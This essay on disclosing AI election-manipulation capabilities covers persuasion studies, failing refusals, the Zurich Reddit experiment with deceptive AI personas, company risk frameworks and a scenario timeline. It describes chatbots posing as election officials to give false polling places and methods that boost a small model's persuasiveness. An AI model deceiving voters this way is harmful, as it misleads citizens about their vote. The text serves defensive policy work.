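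By a rough calculation, if somebody controlled every chatbot and gave all of that 8% a conversation as effective as the open one on basic income, always arguing for the same side, opinion among all adults would move by about 1.7 points. If a third of the effect lasted a month, about half a point would remain. That could decide a close ballot measure on an unfamiliar subject, but only if somebody had total control of the chatbots and nobody noticed.

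Some harms would not appear in the vote totals. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters who see many fakes will begin to doubt genuine recordings. That doubt would make it easier for a candidate to dismiss a real recording.

### Why the ordinary procedure breaks down

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw, that the fix will reach the people affected, and that secrecy protects them in the meantime. None of these assumptions holds for an AI's general ability to persuade people.

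No single company can fix the problem by restricting its own model, because a campaign could use another company's. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people, and all of them were persuasive. In a test about college fees for illegal immigrants, a conversation with a model raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

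Even one company would struggle to design a fix, because models persuade by quickly producing many relevant facts, and that same ability makes them useful. The closest thing to a patch is limiting replies to human length and speed, which removed AI's advantage over trained debaters. But the limited version was still as persuasive as those debaters, and the limit would frustrate users who want full answers on other topics.

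Nobody can control every copy of an open-weight model. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive of the draft replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have refused to provide it, but it could not have stopped someone who trained an open-weight model to choose the replies instead.

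Secrecy would achieve little, because the main results are already public. Much of the weakness also lies outside any AI product. People trust familiar voices and well-informed speakers, and social platforms let strangers reach millions of people.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated much of this before chatbots were common. Their paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field, arguing for example that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

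Shevlane and Dafoe argued that those ideas work unusually well for software and may not work elsewhere. In their framework, publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. Publishing helps defenders only if a good defence exists and people will adopt it. Programmers can often patch software within weeks, remove the flaw completely and send the patch to users automatically.

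Physical systems are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Voting machines share some of this difficulty because technicians must update them by hand.

Social habits can be even harder to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Researchers can warn the public about fakes, but the warning may also make people distrust what is true. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

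Their point about defence has held up better than their point about attackers. In 2020 few groups could build a convincing text generator, but now anyone can subscribe to one. An attacker therefore learns very little from another experiment showing that chatbots persuade people. But a method that made a small open-weight model much more persuasive could still help a group that couldn't invent it.

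### Partial remedies

Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that some defence would work against many misuses. Four existing defences indicate how far this is true in elections.

**Model refusals.** Companies can train their models to decline harmful requests, and some of the more capable models decline to manipulate people, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). But in the first of Chen and colleagues' two experiments, the chatbots agreed every time they were asked to argue for one side of a political issue. Refusing such requests would block honest campaigners as well as dishonest ones, who can ask just as politely. Refusals work better against plainly deceptive requests, though not reliably. Ahmed and others at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots during 2026 and still found significant gaps in their safeguards shortly before the midterms. Most of the chatbots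 could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

**Account removal.** OpenAI and X each stopped an operation by closing accounts, but only after newspapers had printed some of the false stories and hundreds of thousands of people had seen the video. Removal makes an operator's work harder and exposes its methods, but the operator can still open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model, which has no provider watching for misuse.

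**Caller verification.** Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. American phone companies digitally sign calls to vouch for the number shown. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, gave them the highest rating even though the number belonged to somebody else, and later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission. Stricter checks would make it harder to use someone else's number, but they do not verify the voice, so a caller with a legitimate number could still imitate the president. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that software to detect artificial voices would require surveillance of private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

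**Official corrections** work best against false information about voting, because election offices decide where the polling places are and can publish the right answer in advance. AI companies can direct users to it. A false accusation against a candidate is harder to correct, since officials may not know the truth and reporters need time to check. On the day the Talarico video appeared, little reliable material about it existed for a chatbot to find. AI companies could at least make their products warn users when a claim is new and has few sources.

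Warnings that protect voters from dishonest chatbots can also make them reject accurate ones, which is the drawback that Shevlane and Dafoe predicted. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people were harder to persuade when they believed ChatGPT was politically biased, even though it was arguing for the consensus among economists.

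Shevlane and Dafoe's argument therefore applies most strongly to general persuasion, which these defences do little to counter. It applies least to false voting information and errors in a single product, where somebody knows the right answer and can supply it.

### Ranking findings by what can be fixed

A finder can place a capability finding on the following scale, which runs from the easiest to fix to the hardest.

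| Finding | Who can fix it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A trick gets one product past its own safeguard | The company that runs the product | Other tricks and other products |
| One chatbot gives wrong answers about voting | The company, using election offices' information | New errors when the model or the rules change |
| A company has told its chatbot to favour one side | The company, probably under outside pressure | Users who have already changed their minds, and the chance of a repeat |
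| A group uses AI to run false accounts | AI companies and social platforms, each for its own accounts | The group, which can return with another model |
| Several chatbots repeat new false claims | Each company, for its own product | The hours before anyone has checked a claim |
| An open-weight model deceives voters on request | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Every existing copy |
| All strong models can change political opinions | Nobody | The ability itself, though companies and platforms can limit how often voters meet it |

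Only a bypassed safeguard closely resembles a software flaw. Wrong voting information is nearly as easy to handle, but the company has to keep testing its chatbot in Spanish as well as English. Secret political instructions are unusual because the company could remove them in minutes but may have written them itself. Outsiders can sometimes detect them by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest.

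To find the right row, a finder can repeat the test on a second company's model and then on an open-weight one. If only the first model fails, its developer can probably fix the problem, but if all of them fail, no developer can fix it alone. The finder should also test the same message in an ordinary leaflet or with a human persuader, to check whether the result depends on AI or only on the message.

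Finders can do harm by confusing a broken safeguard with a general ability of AI. Presenting a broken safeguard as a general danger gives the company responsible an excuse not to fix it. If a finder instead reports a general ability as a defect in one chatbot, the company may restrict that chatbot and announce that it has solved the problem, even though voters can still encounter the same ability in every other model.

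## How to disclose a manipulation capability

When a finder shows that several AI models can mislead voters, various organisations can each make the deception harder to carry out or easier to notice, though none can patch it. The finder can tell them early, ask each for a particular precaution, and publish on a fixed date even if they have not acted.

Nobody knows how to make a model unpersuasive without making it less useful, so the usual deadline for a fix becomes a mitigation period, a fixed time in which named recipients can put named precautions in place. The precautions need to be specific because nobody can check a promise to "address the risk" within 30 days, whereas anyone can check a promise to answer every question about polling places with a link to the state's own lookup page. The length of the period depends on the slowest precaution that would still help before the vote.

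### Two proposals for reporting AI dangers

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI capabilities. It draws on interviews with 66 experts and covers capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security, some of which could also help defenders. Its list includes persuasion and manipulation alongside weapons and hacking.

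Under the plan from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer, contractor or independent researcher reports a capability to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm, before the public hears of them. O'Brien's group estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports. They also asked AI developers to open a clear channel for outsiders to report a capability rather than a broken safeguard.

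One proposal for handling reports of manipulation capabilities tentatively puts CISA in charge of a working group with the Federal Election Commission, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer bureau, the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department's Global Engagement Center. The last two no longer exist, and CISA has lost most of its election staff. President Trump also revoked the 2023 executive order that had made AI companies report some test results to the government. An American who finds a manipulation capability still has no obvious clearinghouse to report it to.

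The plan would work poorly for manipulation capabilities even with a working coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues write that it can succeed only if attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Neither is true of political persuasion, so a long period of secrecy would protect voters very little. The plan's routing is more useful because it gets one report to everyone who can act on it.

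In 2025, Longpre and colleagues called for a standard report for AI flaws, a shared way to send it to every company concerned, and safe harbors for the researchers. No shared channel covers manipulation yet, so finders have to send the report to each recipient themselves, and a common format makes that easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a report identify the model and its developer, describe the tests and results, list existing precautions and state how sensitive the information is. For manipulation, the finder should add what the participants agreed to, what the comparison group saw, how long the effect lasted, which languages the team tested, and whether a second company's model and an open-weight model behaved the same way.

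### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | Precaution to ask for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a tested model | Refuse plainly deceptive requests, link to official voting information, look for accounts already doing this | It controls only its own product and may prefer silence |
| Other developers | Run the same test on their own models | They may ignore a stranger's report about a rival |
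| Social platforms, messaging services and phone companies | Look for coordinated accounts or numbers, act on false voting instructions | Each sees only its own service and may block genuine users |
| Election authorities | Publish the right answers, staff a hotline, brief poll workers | They cannot change a model, and some voters distrust them |
| AI security institutes | Repeat the test and compare models | They generally cannot order a company to change anything |
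| Civil society groups | Warn voters in their own languages, collect reports of real cases | Some take sides, and few are equipped to keep technical details secret |

With a software flaw, the vendor gets a head start because it has to write the fix. A model's developer has a weaker claim to one, because rival models can still be used to manipulate people after it has acted. The finder should therefore send every developer the same report on the same day. O'Brien and colleagues heard from industry that companies hesitated to share test results with each other for fear of leaking trade secrets or breaking competition law. Writing to each developer separately also avoids this problem.

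AI security institutes, such as Britain's, are government bodies that test advanced models. They can tell a finder whether a result holds on other models, and a company will find an institute harder to dismiss than a graduate student. But they work for governments, so a finder should not let an institute decide when the public learns of the result.

Election authorities need much less detail than developers do. A county clerk can prepare for false claims that a polling place has moved without knowing which instructions produced them. Some groundwork already exists. Axios reported that, before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to show voting and registration information from Democracy Works, a non-profit. A finder can ask other developers to do the same. This helps people who ask a chatbot, but not those who get a text message from a fake election official, so the list also includes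 the platforms and phone companies.

### Which rules cover manipulation

The European Union has gone furthest in writing manipulation into its rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

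Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and they must update it if new evidence seriously undermines that explanation. A finder can send the finding to the AI Office and ask whether the company must update its report. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are less useful because they apply after harm has occurred.

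California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that sent thousands of voters to the wrong polling place would not meet that definition. The law protects some employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers.

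OpenAI wrote a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both regimes. It lists election interference under harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three levels of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The lack of levels for manipulation is hard to reconcile with the European code, unless the full version that regulators see contains levels that the public summary leaves out.

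OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release works better against influence operations than testing them beforehand. The argument has some force, because the same paragraph can serve an honest campaign or a fraud, and you can tell which only from how someone uses it. But OpenAI has set no threshold that a finder could show a model has crossed, and it has not committed to any particular response.

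OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger to measure before release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its system for managing severe risks, and said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. A safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance and vaguer than a risk such as biological weapons. The large experiments published since then have weakened the first reason by measuring persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but they have done less to settle what level of persuasion should count as dangerous.

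Five months later, Google moved in the opposite direction by adding a category for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category remains in the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google tests whether a model is approaching a critical level of manipulative ability. If the model reaches that level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company.

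That judgement depends partly on what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if rivals are equally capable and have few safeguards. This is sensible for a single release, but when every leading model fails the same test, each company can point to the others and do nothing. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. A finder can make it harder for companies to point to one another by reporting all the models together and asking each company what it will do if the others act.

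### Safe harbors for people who test AI

Researchers who test a chatbot for manipulation may have to tell it to deceive people, and an automated filter can flag this as the misuse they are studying. The most useful protection is in the European code, which requires companies that sign it to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies must not retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, which should rule out closing a researcher's account.

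In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which lets the company delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

This is an improvement on a promise that a company can withdraw at will, but it leaves gaps. The protection appears to cover evaluators whom the company has accepted, so a researcher with an ordinary paid account should not assume that it applies. A company could also invoke the exception for increased risk against almost any manipulation result, by saying that publishing it would help manipulators. And the code binds only companies that sign it, which Meta, a company that has released many open-weight models, refused to do in July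 2025.

Thirty business days is six weeks, which is too long near an election. Before testing starts, the researcher should ask the company to agree in writing to a shorter limit when a vote is approaching, and to say who decides whether an exception applies. In the United States, where no such code exists, the researcher should ask for written permission that names the deceptive instructions as part of the test.

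### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

No safe harbor from an AI company covers what researchers do to the people in their experiments. For four months, a team from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The team posted 1,783 comments through these accounts without telling the users, according to The Decoder. One account posed as a sexual assault survivor, one as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In their instructions to the model, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

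The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had warned the team the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Live Science reported that the university also promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

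The researchers wanted to know whether AI could persuade people in a real argument, which a laboratory cannot fully reproduce. The question was worthwhile, but it did not justify lying to strangers about surviving an assault. Disclosure also depends on the trust of the people it is meant to protect, and the team had lost that trust before anyone discussed its results.

The Decoder reported that the committee judged the harm minor and, because it considered the findings important, did not require the team to withhold the study. The researchers still decided not to publish. Moderators had feared that publication would encourage more experiments of this kind, which is a fair worry because publication rewards researchers. But a summary had already circulated with the claim that the AI comments persuaded people more often than those of nearly all human users. Dropping the paper left that claim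 in circulation and made it harder to check. The team could have given its data, without usernames, to an independent reviewer, who could have published a short verdict.

When Google's researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, they recruited participants and debriefed them afterwards, according to King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026). Google released the materials so that others could repeat the work. King concedes that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion was a compromise, because participants had agreed to join a study but did not know what their chatbot was doing.

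A test about voting should be stricter than either, for example by using an invented county. If a researcher gives a real voter a false polling place and the voter never reads the correction, the researcher has done the harm that the test was supposed to prevent.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Cryptographers faced a comparable problem in 2026, when AI found weaknesses in mathematics that many organisations share. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

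Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods used across the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They told the public to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are based on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to make that move themselves in several years, and now plan to do it in the first half of 2027.

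Someone who discloses a manipulation capability can copy parts of this approach. Two competitors issued a joint statement recommending a precaution, and they withheld the method. They also committed to taking the precaution themselves by a stated date, so outsiders can check whether they did.

But an organisation can replace a weak cryptographic algorithm, and there is no equivalent fix for the way voters judge a confident, well-informed speaker. Withholding the method also achieves less for elections, because anyone can think of telling a chatbot to pose as an election official, while an attacker in cryptography has to rediscover difficult mathematics.

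The government's role in disclosing weak encryption is the part of that process least suited to elections. Officials have good reason to hear about weak encryption early, and they can coordinate its replacement. In an election, the officials may be candidates or may owe their jobs to one. Someone who discovers a manipulation capability should therefore inform election authorities in several states, run by different political parties, and give none of them a say over the publication date.

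Federal bodies also described the threat differently when the flaws were announced. On December 2, three of them said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Before an election, people would cite whichever statement suited them. The finder should write one sentence on severity and ask every recipient to use it.

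### False polling-place conversations, 60 days before a vote

Suppose a university team finishes a test on September 8, 2028, 60 days before the presidential election. It told four companies' chatbots and one open-weight model to pose as election helpers and convince people that their polling place had moved. Volunteers who had agreed to a study that might include false information each received a mock voter card for an invented county and had to decide where to vote. Of the 200 who talked with a chatbot, 40 chose the false address, compared with 12 of the 200 who read a false leaflet. All five models followed the instructions, with similar results.

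The team first asks a second group to repeat the test on one model from the written instructions. It then separates two findings. Four companies' products produced lies about voting on request, and each company can improve the safeguard that failed. The open-weight model did the same, but nobody can correct the copies people have already downloaded.

Next the team decides how urgent the finding is. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adapting the system CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the response they need, from "track" to "act". Evidence that chatbots can change opinions about taxes belongs near "track", because no quick precaution exists. False polling places call for action, because the harm is specific, officials know the correct locations, and a voter who goes to the wrong place on election day may not get another chance.

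The team allows two weeks.

| Date | Days left | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | 60 | All five developers get the full report, and state election directors get a short warning |
| September 11 | 57 | Platforms, phone companies, an AI security institute and two voter-assistance groups get the parts they need |
| September 15 | 53 | Each recipient says which precaution it will take and when |
| September 22 | 46 | The mitigation period ends and the team warns the public |
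| September 23 | 45 | Deadline for states to send ballots to military and overseas voters |
| October 6 | 32 | The team repeats its test and publishes the results for each company |
| October 20 | 18 | Last day to which a company could ordinarily delay publication under the European code |
| November 7 | 0 | Election day |

These precautions can be taken in two weeks because they need no certification, whereas fixing a voting machine would take much longer. The developers can add a link to official information, tighten their refusals for this kind of request and search their records for accounts that have already tried it. The open-weight model's developer can improve the next version and warn companies that build products on the current one. States can test their lookup pages, publish a hotline number and ask counties to announce any polling place that has moved. The announcements matter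 because real moves make false reports of a move believable.

The team gives the platforms and phone companies examples of the false claims so they know what to look for, but withholds the instructions that produced them. It gives the voter-assistance groups the public warning a few days early so they can translate it. The team chooses two groups with different political leanings, so that neither side can easily call the warning a partisan trick.

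On September 22 the team publishes this notice:

> **Check your polling place with your election office, even if a message says it has moved**
>
> AI chatbots can pose as election officials and give convincing false directions. In a test set in an invented county, one in five volunteers who talked to such a chatbot chose the wrong polling place. The researchers do not know of any real campaign that has done this, but they have not searched private messages for one. Find your polling place on your state's official election website, or call the number on mail from your county. Do not use a link or number from an unexpected message. If you go to the wrong place, ask a poll worker where to vote.

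The notice does not say which chatbots took part. If a company then asks for three more weeks, the team keeps the date, because voters can protect themselves without waiting for the company. The team has already arranged to name the models on October 6, after the second test, which gives each company time and a reason to improve its product. It will name every model that day, including any that still fail, because by then a company's users need the information more than the company needs time.

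If a real campaign starts earlier, the team publishes at once, and the election office announces the correct polling place for the voters affected. The team also sends the office any record of the messages, which investigators may need.

After the election, the team publishes a paper with the test design, the results and the list of who acted. The team leaves out the exact instructions that worked best, but offers them to AI security institutes and to researchers who can show they need them. The paper should appear on a date set in September.

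The team should also be honest about the limits of what it achieved. If the second test finds that all four companies' chatbots now refuse, a dishonest campaign has lost its easiest route but can still use the open-weight model. The study may also have overstated the danger, because the county was invented and volunteers had no familiar polling place to remember, or understated it, because volunteers knew they might be misled.

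### Advertising the method, controlling speech and burying results

The notice on September 22 adds little to what an attacker knows by confirming that chatbots can lie about voting, but it tells many voters something they do not know. Callers have told such lies for decades, and in 2024 an AI copy of President Biden's voice told voters to stay at home. The notice might still give a dishonest campaign the idea, and 46 days is long enough to copy a simple scheme. Details such as a ranking of the most obedient models would save an attacker some work, which is a reason to hold them back until the companies have had a chance to respond.

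The objection is much stronger when the finder has invented a new method. If a researcher discovers a cheap way to train a small open-weight model to deceive people far better than existing ones, no recipient can withdraw the method once it is public. The researcher should warn that such an improvement is possible, show the evidence to an institute or another trusted reviewer, and keep the method private for as long as that makes a difference.

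The second objection is that governments will use warnings about manipulation to control what people say. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a federal working group on "deception, persuasion, manipulation, and political strategy", with members from the FBI and other agencies. They meant it to respond to dangerous AI, but every lawful campaign also uses persuasion and political strategy. An administration could use that remit to harass its opponents.

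The finder can reduce this danger by limiting the report to false statements about when, where and how to vote, which officials can correct from their own records. The report should exclude claims about candidates and policies. Election offices should respond mainly by publishing the correct information. If an office asks a platform to remove something, it should publish the request, the false statement and the correct one, so that the public can judge whether the office was targeting a factual error or an opinion. These limits exclude much political deception, but they are justified in a procedure that involves the government.

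The third objection, that companies will hide the results, has the most evidence. OpenAI usually publishes flaws it finds in other companies' software only with the owner's consent, and the European code lets companies delay publication of outsiders' findings for six weeks or more. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. Manipulation findings could also be kept private, especially those a company makes about its own models before release, because no outsider would know what to ask for.

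An independent finder can prevent this by sending the report to several recipients at once and never making publication depend on their consent. When a company makes the finding itself, regulators or the company have to provide the remedy. The AI Office could ask each company that signed the code how many manipulation tests it ran, what the results were and what it changed in response. Companies could also publish this information voluntarily without revealing any instructions. They could record a hash of each finding when they make it, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that they could not later deny having known about it.
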